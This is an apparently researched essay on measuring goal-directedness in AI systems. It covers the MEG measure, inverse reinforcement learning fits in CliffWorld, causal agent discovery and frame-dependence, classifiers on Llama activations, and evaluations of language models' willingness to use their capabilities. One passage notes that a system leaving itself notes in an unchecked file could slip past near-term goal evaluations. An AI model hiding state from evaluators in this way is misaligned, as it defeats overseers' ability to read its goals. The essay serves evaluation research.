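This is nearly the same calculation as inverse reinforcement learning with a neural-network reward, which Gleave and Toyer show finds the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. MEG subtracts the log-probability of the demonstrations under random guessing from their log-probability under the fitted model, and reports the difference instead of the reward function. Gleave and Toyer warn that the original justification, based on matching features, is lost when the reward is non-linear. MEG still has a justification, because for each utility function the model is the most random policy with a given expected utility.

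### Why the search gives a lower bound

The search over β alone can't get stuck at a lower peak, because the log-likelihood is concave in β. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the log-likelihood is also concave when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, so gradient ascent finds the best weights. When the reward is a neural network, the log-likelihood generally isn't concave, and the search can end at a utility function that no small change improves, even though a very different one would predict the system better.

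The true score is the highest score of any utility function in the class. The search tries only functions in the class, so its result is a lower bound on the true score wherever it stops. If the observer estimates the expected utilities by sampling, the bound is only approximate.

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that a similar algorithm approaches the best possible reward when the reward is a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer. The bound on the number of steps grows as the inverse eighth power of the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. The proof makes it plausible that wide networks rarely get badly stuck, but an evaluator can't use it to determine how far a particular run fell short.

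### CliffWorld without a named goal

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithm in CliffWorld, the windy grid with a cliff along its top row, using a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The right-hand column gives the mean and spread across several runs with different random initial parameters. All scores are in nats.

| Policy | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
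| Optimal, goal region of length two | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| Optimal, goal region of length three | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| Optimal, goal region of length four | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 70% random moves | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |

As the goal region grows, the known-utility score falls by about half, but the unknown-utility score hardly changes. This is because an optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares and stays around them. Maps of where the policies spend their time show that the policy for the longest region heads for the same small area throughout. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour better than the actual reward, because it excludes the more distant goal squares, which the policy could have used but didn't. Fewer policies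 do well on this narrower goal, so success is stronger evidence of goal-directedness.

The mean of 34.3 in the first row is too low to be the true score of the class. The actual reward depends only on the square, and a network with 256 hidden units can represent any assignment of utilities to 40 squares. The class therefore includes the actual reward, and its score must be at least 37.8. The search missed at least 3.5 nats on average, and the large spread suggests that runs from different starting points ended at different solutions. Each run gives a valid lower bound, so the best estimate is the highest score rather than the average. An evaluator who already has a known-utility score of 37.8 can use that instead.

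The shortfall also matters for the other rows, because the four unknown-utility scores for optimal policies differ by at most 3.3 nats, less than the known error in the first of them. These differences are too small to show that any of these policies is more goal-directed than another. On a grid this small, a table with one utility per square would have avoided the problem. The table is a weighted sum of 40 features, so the log-likelihood would have been concave and the search would have approached the true maximum. A network is useful when there are too many states to list.

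The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 for the policy with 10 per cent random moves is even larger, probably more because of how different utility functions treat its mistakes than because of a narrower goal. The mistakes lowered the policy's known-utility score, partly because the actual reward penalises some of them heavily, such as stepping onto the cliff. The class contains utility functions under which those mistakes are minor. In the earlier example of ten choices, treating all mistakes as equally bad raised the score from 1.3 to 10.4.

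At this error rate the fit is close to the best possible. Where one of the four moves is best, an observer who knew the policy exactly would gain 1.04 nats per step, which is 75 per cent of the 1.39 nats for a policy that never errs. The score of 26.1 is 76 per cent of the optimal policy's 34.3. At 50 per cent random moves, the observer would gain 23 per cent of the maximum, but the score is only 8 per cent of the optimal policy's, so the fitted utility function misses most of what is predictable. Either the search again failed to find the best utility function, or no utility function defined on the squares makes mistakes equally common everywhere.

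A high score for a class of utility functions shows that the system behaves as if it were pursuing something in the class, but the best-fitting utility function need not be its goal. For example, the policy with 10 per cent random moves was built to earn the CliffWorld reward, yet some other utility function describes it ten times better. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour.

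### Means that look like ends

If a system pursues some distant outcome, it usually has to bring about other things along the way. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about when these intermediate steps also look like goals. Let T be the target variables and S some other variables, and suppose that S screens off T from the system's decisions. This means that every path in the causal diagram by which the decisions could be related to T is blocked once S is fixed. Then

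MEG(T) ≤ MEG(S)

so the system appears at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T.

The proof constructs a copy of each goal. Take any utility function U_T of the target variables, and give each value s of the intermediate variables the utility that it leads to on average:

U_S(s) = Σ over t of P(t | s) × U_T(t)

Because S screens off T, the probabilities P(t | s) are the same whatever policy the system follows. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T. The most random policy that reaches a given expected utility is then also the same for both. So every maximum entropy policy for a function of T is also one for a function of S, and a maximum over the second set can't be lower than a maximum over the first. (The published proof prints this inclusion the wrong way round, but the argument is sound.)

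The two scores can differ, for example when a mouse chooses among three rooms. Rooms A and B contain cheese 90 per cent of the time, and room C 10 per cent. The mouse always goes to A. Once the room is fixed, the mouse's choice has no further effect on whether it finds cheese, so the theorem applies. The mouse scores ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41, if the target is cheese, because an optimal policy could use A or B. It scores ln 3, or 1.10, if the target is the room, because a utility function can then reward A alone.

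The condition must hold for every policy the system might have followed, not only in its recorded behaviour. The corridor mouse that always finds the cheese meets it only in its records, where the end it reaches fully reveals its choice, so the choice seems to have no further connection with the cheese. But the position of the cheese affects both the choice and the result, and a different mouse could reach the same end and find nothing. The mouse scores 0.69 for the cheese and zero for the end it reaches, because it wants to be at different ends on different occasions. The theorem does apply if S also includes the position of the cheese.

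The theorem is useful because evaluators can't wait years to see what a system was aiming for. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent directed at next week's outcomes must also be directed at tomorrow's. An evaluator could therefore look only at the near future without missing longer-term goals, provided that tomorrow's variables include everything through which today's actions could affect next week. This condition is hard to meet for a system that can, for instance, leave itself notes in a file nobody checks. The theorem also orders only the true scores, so a search that returns lower bounds on them could still find a lower number for tomorrow than for next week.

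The drawback is that the score can't distinguish what the system wants from what it merely uses. The three-room mouse scores higher for being in room A than for cheese, even if cheese is all it cares about. An experimenter could test which one it wants by moving the cheese to room C and watching whether the mouse follows. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the general conditions for identifying an agent's goal from its behaviour. The observer must be able to design environments and test the agent in them, and must assume full observability, optimal pursuit of the goal and perfect generalisation to new environments.

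### A maximum compared with a weighted average

Adding utility functions to a class can raise its MEG score but never lower it, because the old best member is still there. In the Bayesian comparison, however, each added goal reduces the prior weight on the others. Extending the list from four goals to 100, when none of the new ones fitted, changed the classification of the ten-step corridor from agent to device. The same extension would not change a MEG score.

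The usual bound for mixtures, which Orseau and colleagues rely on, limits the difference between the two methods. With N equally weighted goals,

ln(best likelihood) − ln N ≤ ln(average likelihood) ≤ ln(best likelihood)

With 100 goals, the average is at most 4.6 nats below the maximum. This limit applies to the total over all observed behaviour, so it matters a lot for a single short path and very little for a thousand. A neural network represents infinitely many utility functions, so no such fixed limit applies, and the two methods can differ by much more.

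Larger classes of utility functions give higher scores, so two systems are comparable only if the observer scores both with the same class. A system that scores 26 nats for an unknown utility function is not necessarily more goal-directed than one that scores 20 nats for a known one. For example, the CliffWorld policy with 10 per cent random moves scores 26.1 with one class and 2.4 with another.

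The maximum also favours more specific goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could distinguish a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it in less than some number of minutes. If the target variables are the result and the duration, the class includes every utility function of the result alone, so the score is at least as high as with the result alone. Adding target variables can therefore never lower the score, however little they help. A weighted average can give the simpler description a higher score, because a more detailed list spreads the prior weight over more goals. An observer who uses MEG can get a similar effect by subtracting a penalty for complexity, but choosing the penalty brings back part of the problem of choosing a prior.

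### Overfitting to a few trajectories

If the observer has recordings instead of the system's policy, taking the maximum over many utility functions can make random behavior look goal-directed. Suppose the target variable is which of three tunnels a mouse enters, and the mouse picks one at random, so its true score is zero. After a single trial, some utility function makes the chosen tunnel the only good one, and the mouse gets the highest possible score, 1.10 nats. The average score is about 0.1 nats with ten trials and about 0.01 with a hundred.

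More flexible classes of utility function need more data. As a rough rule, once there are enough trajectories for the approximation to hold, each adjustable number in the utility function adds half a nat to the total log-likelihood of a random system. A table of utilities for the 40 squares of CliffWorld could therefore add nearly 20 nats, or about 0.2 per trajectory over a hundred trajectories. The published CliffWorld scores don't have this problem because they were calculated directly from the policies.

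For a known utility function, an average over recorded trajectories is a consistent but biased estimate of the score, although MacDermott and colleagues describe it as unbiased. It approaches the true score as the number of trajectories grows. The average is an unbiased estimate of how well any one model predicts the system, but choosing the model that did best on the same recordings biases the result upwards, even if β is the only thing to choose. Choosing a utility function as well makes the bias larger.

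This undermines the guarantee of a lower bound. An incomplete search makes the score too low and a small sample makes it too high, so a score from a network fitted to a few recordings could be wrong in either direction. The standard remedy in machine learning is to fit θ and β to some of the trajectories and calculate the score on the rest. Because the held-out trajectories weren't used to choose the model, the result is an unbiased estimate of that model's predictive gain, and that gain can't exceed the true score for the class. The observer has to limit β when fitting. After one trial with the random mouse, an unlimited fit gives zero probability to the two tunnels the mouse didn't enter, and the held-out score drops to minus infinity if the mouse enters either of them in a held-out trial.

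## How the score depends on variables and observed situations

More data reduces overfitting but doesn't help the observer choose which variables to measure. A poor choice of target variables can make the score meaninglessly high or misleadingly low.

If the targets are the system's own actions and the situations in which it takes them, one utility function over these targets rewards the system for doing exactly what it does, so any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A model that always picks its most probable next word from a vocabulary of 50,000 would score 100 × ln 50,000, or about 1,082 nats, on 100 words of text, the same as a program that printed "the" 100 times.

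MacDermott and colleagues mention only the actions, but the targets must also include the observed situations. Otherwise, the corridor mouse that always finds the cheese scores zero, as it did when the target was the end it reaches. When the targets include both, rewarding each action by the logarithm of its probability, as Rawat and Rust do, reproduces even a random policy. The score is then the highest possible entropy minus the policy's entropy, so it measures only how predictable the system is.

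An observer can also leave out what the system wants. Suppose the mouse is cold and always goes to the end of the corridor with a heater, but the observer records only whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter places the heater and the cheese independently, the mouse finds the cheese half the time and scores zero for cheese, though it would have scored 0.69 for the heater. If the heater is at the cheese's end 80 per cent of the time, the mouse scores 0.19 for cheese, the same as a mouse that wants cheese and errs one time in five. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. A low score for those variables doesn't mean the system lacks a goal.

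### Splitting an action in two

The observer also decides how finely to describe the actions. Suppose the cheese is always at the left end, and the mouse can go left or right. An observer might split going right into two actions, depending on which foot the mouse moves first. The mouse can still reach only the same two ends, but if it chooses randomly among the three actions with equal probability, it gets the cheese a third of the time instead of half.

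For a mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best maximum entropy policy gives probability 0.8 to going left and 0.1 to each of the two kinds of going right. The average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.1, or −0.64, compared with −1.10 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.46 nats, up from 0.19 with a single right action. Splitting the left action instead lowers the score from 0.19 to 0.04.

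| Actions counted | Random success rate | Mouse that always succeeds | Mouse that succeeds 80% of the time | Mouse that succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Left, two kinds of right | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Two kinds of left, right | 2/3 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

In the last column, a mouse that chooses its direction by coin toss looks random in the first row, slightly keen on cheese in the second and slightly averse to it in the third. The effect is much smaller if the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, because the extra action makes chance success less likely on one side and more likely on the other. Splitting the right action then raises the 80 per cent mouse's score only from 0.19 to 0.21.

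Researchers who model human choices know this as the duplicates problem. *LESS is More* (2020) explains that the exponential choice rule, which MEG also uses, gives a duplicated option too much weight. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the rule from axioms. The extra weight follows from one of them, which requires the relative probability of two actions to be the same whatever other actions are available. Adding a second way of going right can't change the ratio between the probabilities of going left and of going right the first way, so the total probability of going right has to increase. Pitis considers the axiom compelling when the actions are independent, but not when they are similar.

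*LESS is More* describes one remedy, which is to model the mouse as choosing first a direction and then a foot. This restores the original scores, but the observer has to know that direction matters and the choice of foot doesn't. That distinction is easy to draw for a mouse in a corridor, but much harder for a robot whose motors accept any setting in a continuous range.

### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

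Rajcic and Søgaard propose several cases in which they think MEG's definition fails. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so all policies have the same expected utility and a score of zero. This contradicts their objection that the definition counts any system as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

They acknowledge this in a footnote, but add that zero is also the highest score any behaviour can get in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This tie is harmless, because it means that the goal doesn't help to predict any of these behaviours. However, a hungry mouse that checks every corner can score zero for cheese, and would score higher if there were some cheese in the grid.

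A stone that craves cheese but can't move also scores zero, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle this case. The falling stone scored 13.9 nats only because the observer treated its direction as a choice among four moves. The two stones score differently because the observer gives them different lists of actions.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They suspect that the answer depends on the formalisation, because the theorem about systems without influence applies only if there is no causal arrow from the mouse's move to its fate, and an observer could draw one. Even with that arrow, the definition gives zero, because every policy certainly leads to the same fate. If the observer also records the side from which the mouse enters, a mouse that always enters from the left can score 0.69 for doing so.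 The answer does depend on the variables, as they suspect, but both answers are reasonable.

Their question about how specifically to describe a goal is harder. In general, they ask how to distinguish a goal with several conditions from the same goal with one more. Sometimes behaviour is enough. Suppose three tunnels contain cheddar, brie and nothing. A mouse that always takes the cheddar scores 0.41 for getting cheese and 1.10 for the kind of cheese it gets, while a mouse that takes either cheese equally often scores 0.41 for both. But if cheddar is the only cheese in the maze, the goals "cheese" and "cheddar" predict the same moves. Behaviour also can't settle their question of whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy the mouse. This objection stands, but it applies to any measure that uses only behaviour, and an observer can weaken it by offering more kinds of cheese.

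### Two mice

In the last case, two mice share a grid and decide simultaneously. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Rajcic and Søgaard draw an arrow from each decision to the other, which creates a cycle. They conclude that the joint probability no longer splits into separate factors and that the problem becomes intractable.

The description is inconsistent. If the mice move at the same time, neither can see the other's move before making its own, so the diagram should have no arrow between their moves. If one mouse reacts to the other's previous move, the arrow runs forward in time and doesn't create a cycle.

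In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) diagram a standard simultaneous game in which two people choose between the opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, the first gets 2 points and the second gets 1. If both go to the football, these payoffs are swapped. If they go to different places, neither gets anything. The diagram has arrows from both choices to both payoffs, but none between the choices. The players' decision rules do form a cycle, because each player's best rule depends on the other's.

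MEG doesn't need to resolve that cycle, because an observer can treat the second mouse's policy as part of the environment while scoring the first, and then do the reverse. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that working out how two rational players would behave can take an enormous amount of computation, but the observer can skip this step because it is measuring the mice's actual behavior.

Having a second player can still cause a problem, because MEG can differ between equilibria even though each player is doing as well as possible against the other in both. In one equilibrium of the opera game, the first player goes to the opera with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The first player then expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 points from the opera and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 points from the football. Every policy has the same expected utility for this player, so MEG is zero, and the same is true of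 the second player. In another equilibrium, both players always go to the opera, and each has an MEG of 0.69.

### Policies that part at the first step

The other player's behaviour is only one part of the situation that is held fixed when a score is calculated. MEG is an average over the situations that a system's own behaviour leads to, so it doesn't reflect what the system would do in other situations. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can therefore have arbitrarily different scores.

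For example, suppose a maze has a left wing and a right wing, each with ten junctions in a row and four ways to go at each junction. In the left wing, one sequence of ten turns leads to cheese, and the right wing has no cheese. Two mice know the correct sequence and would follow it whenever they were in the left wing, so their policies differ only at the entrance. The first mouse goes left and gets the cheese, so it scores ln 2 + 10 × ln 4, or 14.6 nats. The second mouse goes right and never gets the cheese, but a random mouse almost never does either, so the second mouse scores less than a millionth of a nat.

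The second mouse would score 13.9 nats if an experimenter put it inside the left wing. An obvious remedy is to vary the starting point, but the score then also depends on which starting points the observer chooses and how often they use each one.

The same limitation applies to goals that happen to coincide. If the heater and the cheese are always at the same end of the corridor, a mouse that wants only warmth scores 0.69 for cheese until the experimenter moves the heater.

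### Would the system adapt?

Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to seal a bottle, and an observer treats its size as a choice among ten possible sizes, only one of which fits. With a utility function that rewards a sealed bottle, the rock scores ln 10, or 2.30 nats. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example, a rock that blocks a pipe, to criticise definitions that consider only what a system actually does. It proposes calling a system an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. By this definition the rock isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the neck of the bottle were wider.

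Their method looks for agents by experiment. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses left or right. The squares are icy, and the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and going left 30 per cent. The experimenter gives the mouse repeated trials, so that it can learn about any change, and proceeds as follows:

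1. Change one feature of the environment while keeping the rest fixed. The mouse switches to going left if the cheese is now usually on the left, or if the ice now usually carries it the wrong way.
2. Make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse no longer responds to changes in the cheese either, so it had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve.

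The algorithm then labels the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change.

This test can disagree sharply with MEG. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because these policies stay fixed after training, but MEG can give such a policy a high score even when it is considered apart from its training process. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, as is the policy together with its training process, because the designers or the training would have produced a different rule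 for a different world.

Including the training process can reveal influence that is hard to see in the policy. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender trained to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user, a design meant to remove any incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and training would produce a different recommender. The whole system therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues count as goal-directed influence.

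MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom helped develop this method, make several criticisms of it. The experimenter has to label by hand which variables describe events, such as where the cheese is today, and which describe mechanisms, such as how often it is on the left. Someone can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, but the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. As guidance, Kenton and colleagues say that a change in a mechanism lasts long enough for the system to learn about it. But that depends on how fast the system learns, which the diagram doesn't show.

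Another criticism is that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. It can't show that a mouse that adapts to most changes is more goal-directed than one that adapts to hardly any. MEG, on the other hand, has no built-in test of what happens when the environment changes, which MacDermott and colleagues call its main drawback. They suggest that calculating MEG in deliberately altered environments might fix this.

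That would work for the rock. Suppose the experimenter tries it in bottles with ten different neck sizes, all equally common. It fits one bottle in ten, as often as a rock of random size would, so its score falls from 2.30 nats to zero. A rock that changed size to fit every bottle would still score 2.30 nats.

### Groups and constant goals

Jørgensen and colleagues extend this causal approach to groups. They count a variable as an agent if its decision rule is a best response for some utility function, however the rest of the model changes. They acknowledge that this makes everything an agent, because any behaviour is a best response for a constant utility function. Describing a variable this way, they say, avoids false predictions only by making no substantial predictions.

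To exclude these cases, they define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs in at least two settings of the model. The rock fails this condition. But the definition still allows a constant utility function, so it would admit a cork that swells in some bottles and shrinks in others, whether or not it seals any of them. MEG needs no extra condition, since a constant utility function always gives a score of zero.

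Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model that treats it as a single agent correctly predicts what the group does, including when someone intervenes on its parts. One example is actor–critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor picks the actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at high reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single agent that maximises reward is a valid simplification of the two.

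The researchers also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with predicting no change, this reduced the error by 95.0 per cent under a voting scheme that uses payments to encourage honesty, and by 88.6 per cent when each country adopted its median vote. It increased the error by 9.3 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. This ranking seems right, but choosing a citizen at random makes the outcome hard for any model to predict, so the last result only partly reflects how united the countries were.

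### Is agency relative to a frame?

The actor–critic system contains two agents or one, depending on how finely the observer describes it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency always depends on such choices. They adopt a definition from the philosophy of biology in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They claim that checking each of these four conditions requires an arbitrary commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

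The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick could be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, an engineer working with a neural network that learns by reinforcement could treat the entire network and its random number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. The optimal policy can differ between the two.

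Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three, their algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and correctness the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility.

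The most familiar premise is the one about goals, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always chooses 20 degrees appears to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires a further principle, such as simplicity or maximum entropy, and they count that principle as part of the frame.

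Abel and colleagues' last premise is that whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed policy that turns left at a red light and right at a green one adapts to the light if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule itself counts. Since an agent has to meet all four conditions, they conclude that whether something is an agent also depends on the frame.

The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical and gives neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. It also leaves open how to choose a frame, although it mentions predictive usefulness as a possible standard. If some frames predict better than others, an observer has a reason to prefer them, so "arbitrary" may be the wrong word for the choice.

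The most serious objection is that some systems seem to determine their own frame. A bacterium builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and it dies if it stops. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) define goal-directedness in organisms as maintenance biased towards staying viable, so an organism's survival sets the standard of success. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) adds that requiring an outside agent to draw a system's boundary leads to an infinite regress, presumably because something else must then draw the outside agent's boundary. In *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, the science writer Philip Ball, whom Abel and colleagues cite, defends agency as a real property of living things. He compares it to phase transitions, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules.

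For organisms, the objection that some frames are better than others seems right. Abel and colleagues could reply that choosing self-maintenance as the standard is itself a commitment, but so is choosing any definition. People had to decide what "boiling" means, and water still boils at 100°C at sea level regardless of what anyone prefers.

The case for a natural boundary is much weaker for a trained network, which doesn't maintain its weights or repair its boundary. Engineers decide where the network ends and its surroundings begin. An evaluator therefore has to choose the frame, and predictive success is a sensible criterion. But MEG scores from different frames aren't directly comparable. For example, the score of the mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time rose by 0.27 nats when the observer began counting its feet.

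## Tests on trained networks and language models

Orseau and colleagues chose their triangle's moves by hand, and MacDermott and colleagues built their CliffWorld policies by a known method. A trained network is harder to score, because an observer can rarely list its possible goals or calculate the likelihoods. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera train a classifier to make the comparison instead of calculating the likelihoods.

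### Learning the comparison from examples

Xu and Rivera consider two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a random action for every state. The other is to draw a random reward function, with a reward between −1 and 1 for every move, and then find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. A policy's score is

G(policy) = P(policy | random reward, then near-optimal policy) / P(policy | random policy)

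Suppose a mouse has two rooms, can stay or switch at each step, and values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Of its four policies, "settle in the left room" is optimal for 35.4 per cent of random reward functions, "settle in the right room" for another 35.4 per cent, and "keep switching" for 29.2 per cent. "Stay wherever you are" is almost never optimal, because one room is nearly always better than the other. Dividing each share by 25 per cent, the chance of drawing that policy at random, gives scores of 1.42, 1.42, 1.17 and 0. A lectern described as wanting to stay where it is would therefore get the lowest possible score.

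In larger environments nobody can list all the reward functions, so a classifier estimates the ratio. The researchers generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train the classifier to output p, the probability that a policy came from a reward function. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier outputs

p = P(policy | reward) / [P(policy | reward) + P(policy | random)]

and rearranging gives G = p / (1 − p). An output of 0.8 therefore means a score of 4. These are the posterior odds of Orseau and colleagues at equal priors, with random reward functions in place of the four balloons and random tables of actions in place of the devices. The choice of prior over goals is still there, hidden in the way the researchers draw the rewards.

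Xu and Rivera tested the idea on 10,000 small MDPs, each with ten states, four actions and a way to stay put in every state. How often a policy stayed put best predicted whether it was random or optimised. Random policies stayed put more often, while optimised ones tended to pass through states with more exits. In the two-room example, a mouse following a random policy stops at the first place where the policy's action happens to be "stay", but one following an optimised policy travels to somewhere worth staying. A neural network classified the policies no better than logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features.

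The researchers also tried to distinguish policies for sparse reward functions, which reward only some moves, from policies for dense ones. They regard a sparse reward function as a simpler goal that requires more foresight. Their classifiers couldn't tell the two kinds of policy apart. One likely reason is that they chose the number of rewarded moves uniformly at random, from one up to the total, so the average sparse function still rewarded about half of the moves.

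The researchers then tried a harder case, Taxi, a standard test game with 500 states in which a taxi drives around a small grid, picks up a passenger and drops the passenger at a destination. They trained 50 policies on random rewards in one per cent of the states and 50 on random rewards in every state, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. But the classifiers then rated policies trained on the game's own reward, which is fairly sparse, as strongly dense.

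In a further check, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings stayed about the same. They then swapped the actions in pairs, which exchanged north with south and east with west. The taxi now drove the wrong way at every turn, but its rating was still the same. They concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting how often a policy stayed put, and called the Taxi results inconclusive. Staying put separated the two kinds of policy in the training examples, so the classifiers could tell them apart without learning anything closer to pursuing a goal.

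### One token or all of them

The last experiment used Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training normally penalises the model for poor predictions of every token. The researchers fine-tuned some copies this way on school mathematics problems. For other copies, they counted only the error on one randomly chosen token in each text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text.

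When the researchers applied this classifier to copies fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, it ranked one-token training as sparsest, then ten-token training, then all-token training, as expected. They report an accuracy above 70 per cent for the all-token models. The classifier labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between whole answers, as sparse about 66 per cent of the time.

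This shows that the training method affects the activations, but it is doubtful that the effect has anything to do with goals. A sparse reward can require planning because the system has to find a long sequence of actions that leads to it. The one-token loss doesn't require this, since it still supplies the right answer for the token it scores. The expected error on a randomly chosen token equals the average error over all the tokens, so scoring one token trains the model towards the same objective as scoring them all, but with a noisier and weaker signal. A classifier that detected how much useful signal a copy had received would put the three kinds of training in the same order. Xu and Rivera warn that their classifiers may have picked up features of the fine-tuning process.

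### Goals in the raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any classifier can find goals inside a network, and they tested a simple case. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then tested whether a second classifier could identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different sets of weights can implement the same goal.

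The weights must have contained the information, though, if the two tasks called for different boundaries. A linear network with several layers computes the product of its weight matrices, so multiplying them gives the boundary it draws between the clouds. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary and differs between networks, which makes the raw weights hard for a classifier to compare. The experiment shows only that this way of reading the weights fails. An observer could also have identified each network's task without the weights, by giving it some points and looking at its answers.

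The argument applies even less to the Llama experiment. All those copies started from the same trained model, so a given unit probably plays a similar role in each. Activations also show how a network responds to an input, which raw weights don't. The argument is stronger against using a single classifier for all networks, because two separately trained models could pursue the same goal by different internal means. Rajcic and Søgaard add that part of a goal can lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow may be directed at cheese without representing cheese.

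### Ability and willingness

MEG can give a weak system that tries hard the same score as a strong one that barely tries, a confusion that *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* sets out to remove. Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, and colleagues define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the capabilities it has towards a given goal:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

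A system that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than random action scores 0. A score above 1 would mean that the observer had underestimated the system's capabilities.

The tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has an error of about 10 per cent. With five blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5. Suppose two models both build towers averaging 16 centimetres, but their measuring skills would allow one to average 16.2 and the other 17.4. The weaker model scores 1/1.2, or 0.83, and the stronger 1/2.4, or 0.42.

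Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could do by testing the parts of the task separately. They ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. A simulation then draws a set of blocks, adds one of the recorded errors to each height, picks the two blocks that are tallest after this change, and records their true height. They use the average over 10,000 simulations as the model's performance at full capability.

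Three other tasks work in a similar way:

- Divide blocks of known heights into two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. The separate tests cover listing the possible arrangements, adding up their heights and choosing the best.
- Work out such an arrangement and build it, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
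- Do all of this without being told the heights.

The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly on the tasks that required measuring. *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

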